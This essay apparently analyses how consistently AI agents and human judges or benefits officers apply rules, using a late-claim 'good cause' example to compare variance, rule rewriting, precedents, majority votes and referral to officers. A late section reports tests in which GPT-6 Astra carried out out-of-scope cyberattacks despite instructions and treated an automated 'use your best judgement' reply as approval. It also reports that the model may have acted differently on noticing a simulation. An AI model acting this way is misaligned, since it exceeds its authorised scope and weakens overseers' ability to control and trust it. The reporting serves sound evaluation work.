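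Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case, as Lawtee describes it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone is injured in a traffic accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

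Press reports say the judges decided correctly 52% of the time overall. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, says that the judges reached inconsistent results and "occasionally" made factual or legal errors. If both descriptions are right, many of the judges' departures can't have been plain mistakes. A perfect score under a standard also means that the researchers had a correct answer in mind, so the case was less open than the hospital claim.

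Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran the broadest comparison. They gave six short cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rules against the justice of the outcome. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than the human participants, and their decisions varied far less.

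Precedents made little difference to the models in this study, whereas GPT-4o had relied heavily on precedent in the war crimes case. The two results may be compatible. If a model already follows a written rule, a precedent that agrees with the rule will not change its decision, but in the war crimes case the precedent supplied much of the law.

The models' response to a change of instruction also suggests that "formalist" describes how they answer a legal question but may not describe everything they do. Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) asked models and ordinary people what counts as reasonable behaviour. When judging whether someone had been negligent, both gave more weight to whether a precaution was common practice than to whether it was worth its cost, although textbooks stress the cost. The models generally noticed the same factors as people but often weighted them differently.

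Formalism wouldn't necessarily hurt the woman from the hospital. Her illness matters because the instruction has an exception for good cause, whereas the war crimes defendant's character was irrelevant under the law. An agent that ignored the illness would be misapplying its instruction. Adding a well-meant phrase such as "decide what is fair" may be the greater risk. If the agent responded as the models did in Katz and Zamir's experiments, it might ignore the 30-day limit altogether.

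### One model run many times is still one decider

Researchers comparing variability often have many people each decide a case once and run one model on it many times. Only the spread in the human decisions then includes differences between decision-makers.

Suppose 100 officers each decide the hospital claim once, and 30 accept it. Perhaps 30 of them would always accept it and 70 would always refuse, or perhaps every officer would accept it three times in ten. The variance is 0.21 in both cases, so one round of decisions cannot distinguish them. If each officer decided the claim a second time, none would change their decision in the first case, while in the second case they would do so 42% of the time. The officers in the first case could agree on a policy, but those in the second already share one that leaves the outcome to chance.

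A model that accepts the claim in 30 of 100 runs resembles the second group, while one that refuses it every time resembles a single officer from the first. Comparing the model that always refuses with the whole first group would make it look much more consistent than people, because those officers disagree with each other, even though each of them is just as consistent on this claim as the model.

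The same problem affects scores. In the office's pilot study, the variance components for its models were 15 for general strictness, 12 for reactions to particular cases and 5 for runs. Suppose an audit of its officers gives 20, 25 and 15. With the prompt held fixed, the office could compare them in three ways:

| Comparison | Officers' variance | Models' variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many officers and many models, one decision each | 60 | 32 | 1.9 |
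| The same officer and the same model, repeatedly | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Many officers once, one model repeatedly | 60 | 5 | 12 |

The third comparison is appropriate if the office replaces all its officers with one model. A claimant's score would then depend much less on luck, and comparing 60 with 5 describes that change. The model's own strictness and habits would still affect her score, but as a bias shared by all claimants. The third comparison can't show that models as a group judge more alike than people do.

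Different models may not agree with one another. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study of conference calls, differences between the transcripts accounted for only 34% of the variance in seven models' scores. In the 1981 study, differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, so the judges agreed with one another slightly more than the models did. This doesn't show that judges are more consistent, because the tasks were very different and the models were inexpensive ones. The disagreement among the models does show that one model's consistency is weak evidence of how others will score.

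Sample sizes can mislead in a similar way. Arbel treats separate sessions with a model as independent "subjects" and collected more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Separate sessions keep one answer from influencing the next, but a thousand sessions with one model still count as one decision-maker. Katz and Zamir's 50,000 decisions came from only three models, a small sample of decision-makers.

### A matched design

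A fair comparison would put people and models through the same procedure. For example, ten officers and six models could each decide the same 60 claims twice. At the costs assumed earlier, the officers' 1,200 decisions would cost $30,000 at $25 each, and the models' 720 would cost $360. This expense may be one reason so many studies don't collect repeated human decisions.

The models and the officers should work from the same files and the same instruction. If the models had a page of guidance on what counts as "good cause" and the officers had only the phrase, the study would partly measure the effect of the guidance. Likewise, the office should test the models on a second wording only if some of the officers get that wording too.

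The second round is harder to arrange with people than with a model. Hai-Jew quotes the book's warning that people who recognise a problem will repeat their earlier answer. To prevent this, the office could wait a few months, change the names, and mix the old claims with new ones. In a similar 1978 study of university salaries, which Doherty and colleagues describe, 42 faculty members assigned salaries to 175 anonymous profiles, 25 of which were repeats. A model has no memory of the first round if each claim starts a new conversation.

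The repeated decisions separate occasion noise from the other components, just as repeated runs separated run noise from the interaction in the earlier example. If an officer scores the hospital claim at 62 in March and 70 in June, the sample variance of that pair is 4² + 4² = 32. Averaging these variances over all claims and officers gives occasion noise², and the same calculation for the models gives their run component. The other components follow from the mean squares, as they did for the 208 judges, except that stable pattern noise no longer includes occasion noise. With only six models, the estimate of their level noise would still be rough.

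If the office plans to have officers review the agent's drafts, it should add a third group of officers who see the drafts before deciding. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, stresses that it is important to understand how judges interact with such tools. Officers who see a draft may become more consistent simply because they all see the same suggestion. Comparing their decisions with those of officers who work alone would show how much the drafts influence them, including when the drafts are wrong.

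Even a matched design compares only how much the two groups vary. An officer and a model may rank the office's principles differently even if both are perfectly consistent. Buyl and colleagues' discretion discrepancy measures this difference in rankings.

### Mercy or error

In the experiments, judges departed from the law more often than models did. Posner and Saran see this apparent weakness as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided nearly the same way as students, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this second argument with evident amusement. The argument isn't strong, because students may be worse than judges at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still be just as good at applying a precedent. Some of what experienced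 judges do differently may also have causes other than their experience.

The opposite reading is that something irrelevant swayed the judges. A likeable war crimes defendant did better than an unlikeable one whose case was otherwise the same. Calling this mercy ignores that the judges treated the unlikeable defendant more harshly because of how someone had described him. If a judge misread a fact about the traffic accident, that was an error under either reading.

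Posner's explanation for the models' behaviour makes the first reading more plausible. He argues that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, where judges justify their decisions by citing rules and leave out what actually moved them. If experienced judges make allowances that their opinions don't mention, a model trained on those opinions would not learn to make them. But it is also hard to tell a wise allowance from a prejudice when neither appears in the written reasons.

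The office could try to separate the two by comparing versions of a late claim, one in which the claimant was seriously ill and another in which she was not but wrote an unusually charming letter. If officers accept more claims because of the illness, they are responding to something the exception was meant to cover, but if they accept more because of the charm, it is hard to call that mercy. Sympathetic portrayals like the one in the war crimes case may include both kinds of detail, so an effect of "sympathy" could reflect either.

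It could also show the officers how they have been deciding. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 40 accounting students each evaluated 160 hypothetical job offers. The researchers worked out from these evaluations how much weight each student gave to pay, location and other factors. Eleven students later tried to pick out their own weights from all 40 sets, and seven succeeded, although people generally describe their own policies badly. An officer who saw a summary of her decisions might be willing to defend the weight she gave to illness to her colleagues, but consider the weight she gave to a well-written letter a mistake by her own standards.

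When the agent is a model, someone else has to endorse the weights behind its decisions. The office can calculate the same weights from those decisions, but the agent's opinion of them would be just another output. In his lecture, Posner said that models can't reliably explain their own decisions, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the result. He would have a person decide close cases "so we can argue about it."

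## Ways to limit latitude and their effects

Once the office knows where its agent's decisions vary, it can try to narrow the agent's choice by changing the rule, adding guidance or earlier decisions to the prompt, combining several runs, calling in an officer, or restricting what the agent may do. These measures act on different variance components, so the office should know which component is large before choosing a measure.

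### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

Government agencies often turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes a way to automate this. The researchers wrote 12 instructions for reading a rule, adapted from a handbook of legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One calls for a narrow reading based on the ordinary meaning of the words, another for a broad reading based on the rule's purpose, and a third for treating any list in the rule as complete. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, then judged whether a chatbot's answer complied with the rule, once under each reading.

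The study measures disagreement by *entropy*. If a share p of the verdicts are "yes", the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the 12 verdicts is 0 when they all match, 0.41 when one differs, 0.92 when they split eight to four, and 1 when they split evenly.

The researchers used a smaller model to rewrite the rules in two ways. In the simpler method, they gave it a rule and three conversations for which the readings had differed, and it proposed ten revisions. They kept the revision with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement fell below 0.01 or they had completed ten rounds. In the other, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for agreement among the readings and 20% for staying close to the original wording.

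They tried this on the five rules on which readings were most divided, and tested the results on 5,000 real chatbot conversations not used in the rewriting. The table shows the rules in shortened form, with the best revisions among those that most human annotators thought kept the original meaning.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
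| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.34 | 0.02 |

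The drop is large, but three of the revisions replace a duty to do something with a ban. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could fail it under the original rule but would have to pass it under the revised one. Some of the new agreement may therefore come from ordinary conversations that are no longer open to dispute. That is an improvement if the drafter never meant the rule to cover recipes, but it is little evidence that readers would agree on a hard case, such as a history essay that describes torture without condemning it.

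Seven annotators checked whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. When the researchers trained the rewriting model on all five rules together, a majority approved every revision. The simpler method failed this check on four of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include at least one original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Readers will rarely disagree about whether a text contains a song, so the entropy score can't detect this mistake.

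All 12 readings came from one model, so the result doesn't show that different models would agree about the revised rules. It also doesn't address chance variation between runs. If the result carries over to the benefits office, a clearer rule should mainly reduce the interaction between case and model. With ten revisions, 12 readings and 20 test claims, each round would take 2,400 judgements, or $1,200 at the earlier price of $0.50 each.

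An officer would then have to read the winning wording. Suppose the process changed "good cause" to "a documented event that prevented filing for most of the delay". The woman from the hospital would lose every time, because her two-week stay covered less than half of the 41-day delay. The office would have made a policy decision about short hospital stays, perhaps without noticing.

### Telling the model how to read the rule

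The office can instead leave the rule alone and add an instruction on how to interpret it. In a second experiment, the same researchers gave five open models the rules those models had disagreed on most. The models judged the 5,000 conversations first without guidance and then under each of the 12 readings. The table shows the average entropy across the five models.

| Rule, shortened | No guidance | Best of the 12 readings | Worst of the 12 readings |
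|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise everyone's right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Want only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Be cautious | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Guidance usually reduced the disagreement, but much of it remained. No single way of interpreting the rules was best for all of them. Treating lists as complete worked best for the rule on human control and worst for the one on assumptions about the user.

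Narrowing the set of permitted readings can increase entropy, although the paper argues that it cannot. If ten of twelve readings favour accepting a claim and two favour refusing it, the entropy is 0.65. Ruling out eight of the ten leaves two readings on each side and raises the entropy to 1. The paper's claim does hold if only one reading remains and everyone applies it the same way.

Guidance can also create disagreement in cases where the models already agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 readings lowered entropy in the average disputed conversation by more than it raised entropy in the average undisputed one. All 12 still lowered overall entropy, because the models had disagreed about more than 85% of the conversations. Most late claims at the benefits office are probably clear, so guidance with similar effects could add more disagreement there than it removes.

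An interpretive instruction requires little more than a longer prompt and some testing. But the broad and narrow readings each changed many of the models' verdicts, so in choosing a reading to make decisions more consistent, the office would also be choosing outcomes. For the hospital claim, a broad reading would take into account the purpose of the exception, which seems likely to favour the claimant.

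### Earlier decisions as precedents

Courts also limit their own discretion by following earlier decisions. The study lists this among the law's methods and cites Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2024) as an attempt to use it with AI, but does not test it.

The office could put decided claims in the prompt, each with its facts, outcome and reason. A good precedent also settles some claims with different facts. If the office accepted a claim filed 41 days late after two weeks in hospital, it should also accept an otherwise identical claim filed 35 days late after three weeks in hospital. The precedent doesn't settle a claim filed 50 days late after three weeks in hospital, which is stronger in one respect and weaker in another. The office can count how many of last year's claims its precedents would settle in this way before it involves a model.

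However, the model may not follow precedents. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal but had very little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments. The notes that improved grading in Guo and Wolfe's test are weak evidence here, because each note was about the case being graded, whereas a model using a precedent must work out whether the earlier case is similar enough.

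A precedent that the agent follows only weakly can make its decisions less consistent. Suppose the agent accepts the hospital claim in 30% of runs, so two runs disagree 42% of the time. A precedent that raises acceptance to 90% cuts disagreement to 18%, but one that raises it only to 50% increases disagreement to 50%. The office should therefore look at the acceptance rate as well as the variance.

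Precedents can reduce the run component and the interaction between case and model, but choosing them can add variation. If the prompt has room for only five, a search program has to pick them, and two similar claims may get different precedents. The precedents should also be officers' decisions. If the agent's own first decision on a hospital claim became the precedent, a single random draw could determine the decision on every later hospital claim.

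### Majority votes

An office can run the agent several times on each claim and follow the majority. Suppose a single run accepts a claim 70% of the time. Two runs then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A majority of five runs accepts it with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

so two such majorities agree 73% of the time.

| Runs in each vote | Chance that the vote accepts | Chance that two votes agree |
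|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% |
| 11 | 92% | 86% |
| 25 | 98% | 97% |

Voting reduces the effect of chance between runs more slowly than averaging scores does. If a single decision, coded as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.21, the average of five has a variance of 0.042, but the majority decision, which is what the claimant receives, has a variance of 0.14. Voting helps least when the agent is most undecided. If each run accepts a claim 55% of the time, two five-run majorities agree only 52% of the time.

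A majority vote keeps any bias that all the runs share and can make its effect worse. The agent accepts the hospital claim in 30% of single runs, but a majority of five runs would accept it only 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 2%. If her claim deserves to succeed, adding runs makes the office wrong more often. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that averaging reduced variance but did not change bias.

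Drawing the votes from different models would reduce the effect of one model's tendencies, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often they all fail.

Five runs cost $2.50, compared with $0.50 for one, but the office can stop as soon as three agree, because the remaining runs can't change the outcome of the vote. With early stopping, a claim that a run accepts 70% of the time takes 3.9 runs on average, and one that it accepts 99% of the time takes barely more than three.

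### Sending disagreements to an officer

The votes also show which claims are close. The office can set a threshold for sending a claim to an officer instead of following a bare majority. It might refer every claim on which the five runs aren't unanimous, or only those that split three to two. The next table compares the two thresholds for 1,000 invented claims.

| Kind of claim | Number | Share of runs that accept | Referred unless unanimous | Referred only if split 3–2 |
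|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 1% or 99% | 44 | 1 |
| Fairly clear | 70 | 10% or 90% | 29 | 6 |
| Close | 30 | 30% or 70% | 25 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 98 | 20 |

The unanimity threshold refers 98 claims, which costs $2,450 in officers' time at $25 a claim, and catches 25 of the 30 close claims. The looser threshold costs $500 and misses more than half of them. Nearly half of the referrals under unanimity are clear claims on which one run differed from the rest. The office could run each of the 98 claims another five times and refer only those that split again. That would add $245 in runs, reduce the referrals to about 35, and miss about four more close claims.

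Neither threshold helps when all the runs make the same mistake. Suppose the agent nearly always refuses 20 of the clear claims because it misreads a type of hospital letter. The unanimity threshold would refer about one of them. To find the rest, officers have to read some of the unanimous decisions too. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of these mistakes about two times in three, and a sample of 100 about nine times in ten.

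Comparing different models can reveal a mistake that only one of them makes. But Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, so agreement between models isn't a safe reason to skip this sample.

Referral replaces the agent's variation with the officers'. If half the officers would accept the hospital claim, two randomly chosen officers disagree 50% of the time, compared with 42% for two runs of the agent. The office gains somebody who can give a reason for the decision and defend it. It can also make later decisions more consistent by adding the officer's decision to the precedents. The officer should decide without seeing the results of the agent's runs, since people tend to go along with a machine's recommendation.

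Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks for human review, and that evaluators should count this as a success. That seems right for the hospital claim, but if referrals count as successes, an agent that referred every claim would have a perfect record. The office should therefore report the share of claims referred next to any success rate.

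### Limits on what the agent may do

An agent with tools can do harm before it reaches a decision, for instance by sending the woman's medical details to her employer. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. The specification would list the permitted tools and targets, the prohibited actions, when to stop or ask for help, what the agent must verify, and which actions need a person's confirmation. Separate software would then enforce these limits, so that the agent could not waive them. For the benefits office, the list might look like this:

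| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read the claimant's file | Allowed |
| Look up hospital dates | Allowed for this claimant only |
| Contact an employer | Blocked |
| Record an acceptance | Allowed once software has checked the dates |
| Record a refusal | Needs an officer's confirmation |

Such limits prevent the worst outcomes, much as the cap did in the delegation model, but most of them don't affect how the agent weighs a hospital stay. They reduce the variance of its decisions only if they also standardise its evidence. An agent that must check the file and the hospital dates in a fixed order has the same facts in every run, as long as the tools return the same results. Having an officer confirm each refusal can be expensive, at $15,000 if the agent refuses 600 of 1,000 claims.

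Recent tests suggest that the office shouldn't rely on a written limit alone. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers switched off completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

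AISI then tightened the instructions to permit work only on a list of local systems, as Help Net Security also reports. The model still occasionally carried out a complete attack outside the list. It often asked for permission first, but when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took that as approval. An office that sends its agent's questions to an unattended mailbox could create the same problem. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

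OpenAI reports the opposite result from its own tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, because an agent can keep to its limits in ordinary programming and break them in a security test run without its usual safeguards. Neither result is much evidence about late claims, so the office would have to run tests with its own tools.

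GPT-6.2 Astra has since followed, but the AISI test described in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* measured its hacking ability, not whether it stayed within its authorised scope. AISI has also tightened its own controls after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions, and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model's choices.

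Tighter limits can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. If the woman had moved from one hospital to another, an agent that could search only the first hospital's records would find records for only half of her stay.

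### What narrow rules lose in unusual cases

Drafters sometimes leave a rule open on purpose because they can't foresee every case. Courts can also use the absurdity doctrine to set aside a provision when applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. A benefits agent with a closed list of excuses and no way to reach an officer has neither an open rule to interpret nor a way to avoid an absurd result.

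Suppose the office narrows "good cause" to hospital stays, bereavements and lost post. A man then files 80 days late because the office's records listed him as dead and its system rejected his claims. Every model would refuse him on every run, so the votes would be unanimous and the entropy would be 0. His case would look the same in the office's statistics as that of someone who simply forgot.

Such cases can matter a good deal even when rare. If one claimant in a hundred deserves 60 days more than the rule allows, those claimants add 0.01 × 60² = 36 to the expected squared loss, as much as all the ignored variance in the earlier comparison of rules and agents. A random test set of 100 claims would include none of them 37% of the time.

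Measures that leave the wording open can also affect unusual claims. Suppose the office keeps the phrase "good cause", and in one run in five the agent detects the mistaken death record and accepts the man's claim. A majority of five runs would accept it only 6% of the time, because the runs that miss the mistake usually outvote those that detect it. The unanimity threshold would send the claim to an officer 67% of the time, but that would help him only if the officer had the authority to accept an excuse that nobody had thought to list.
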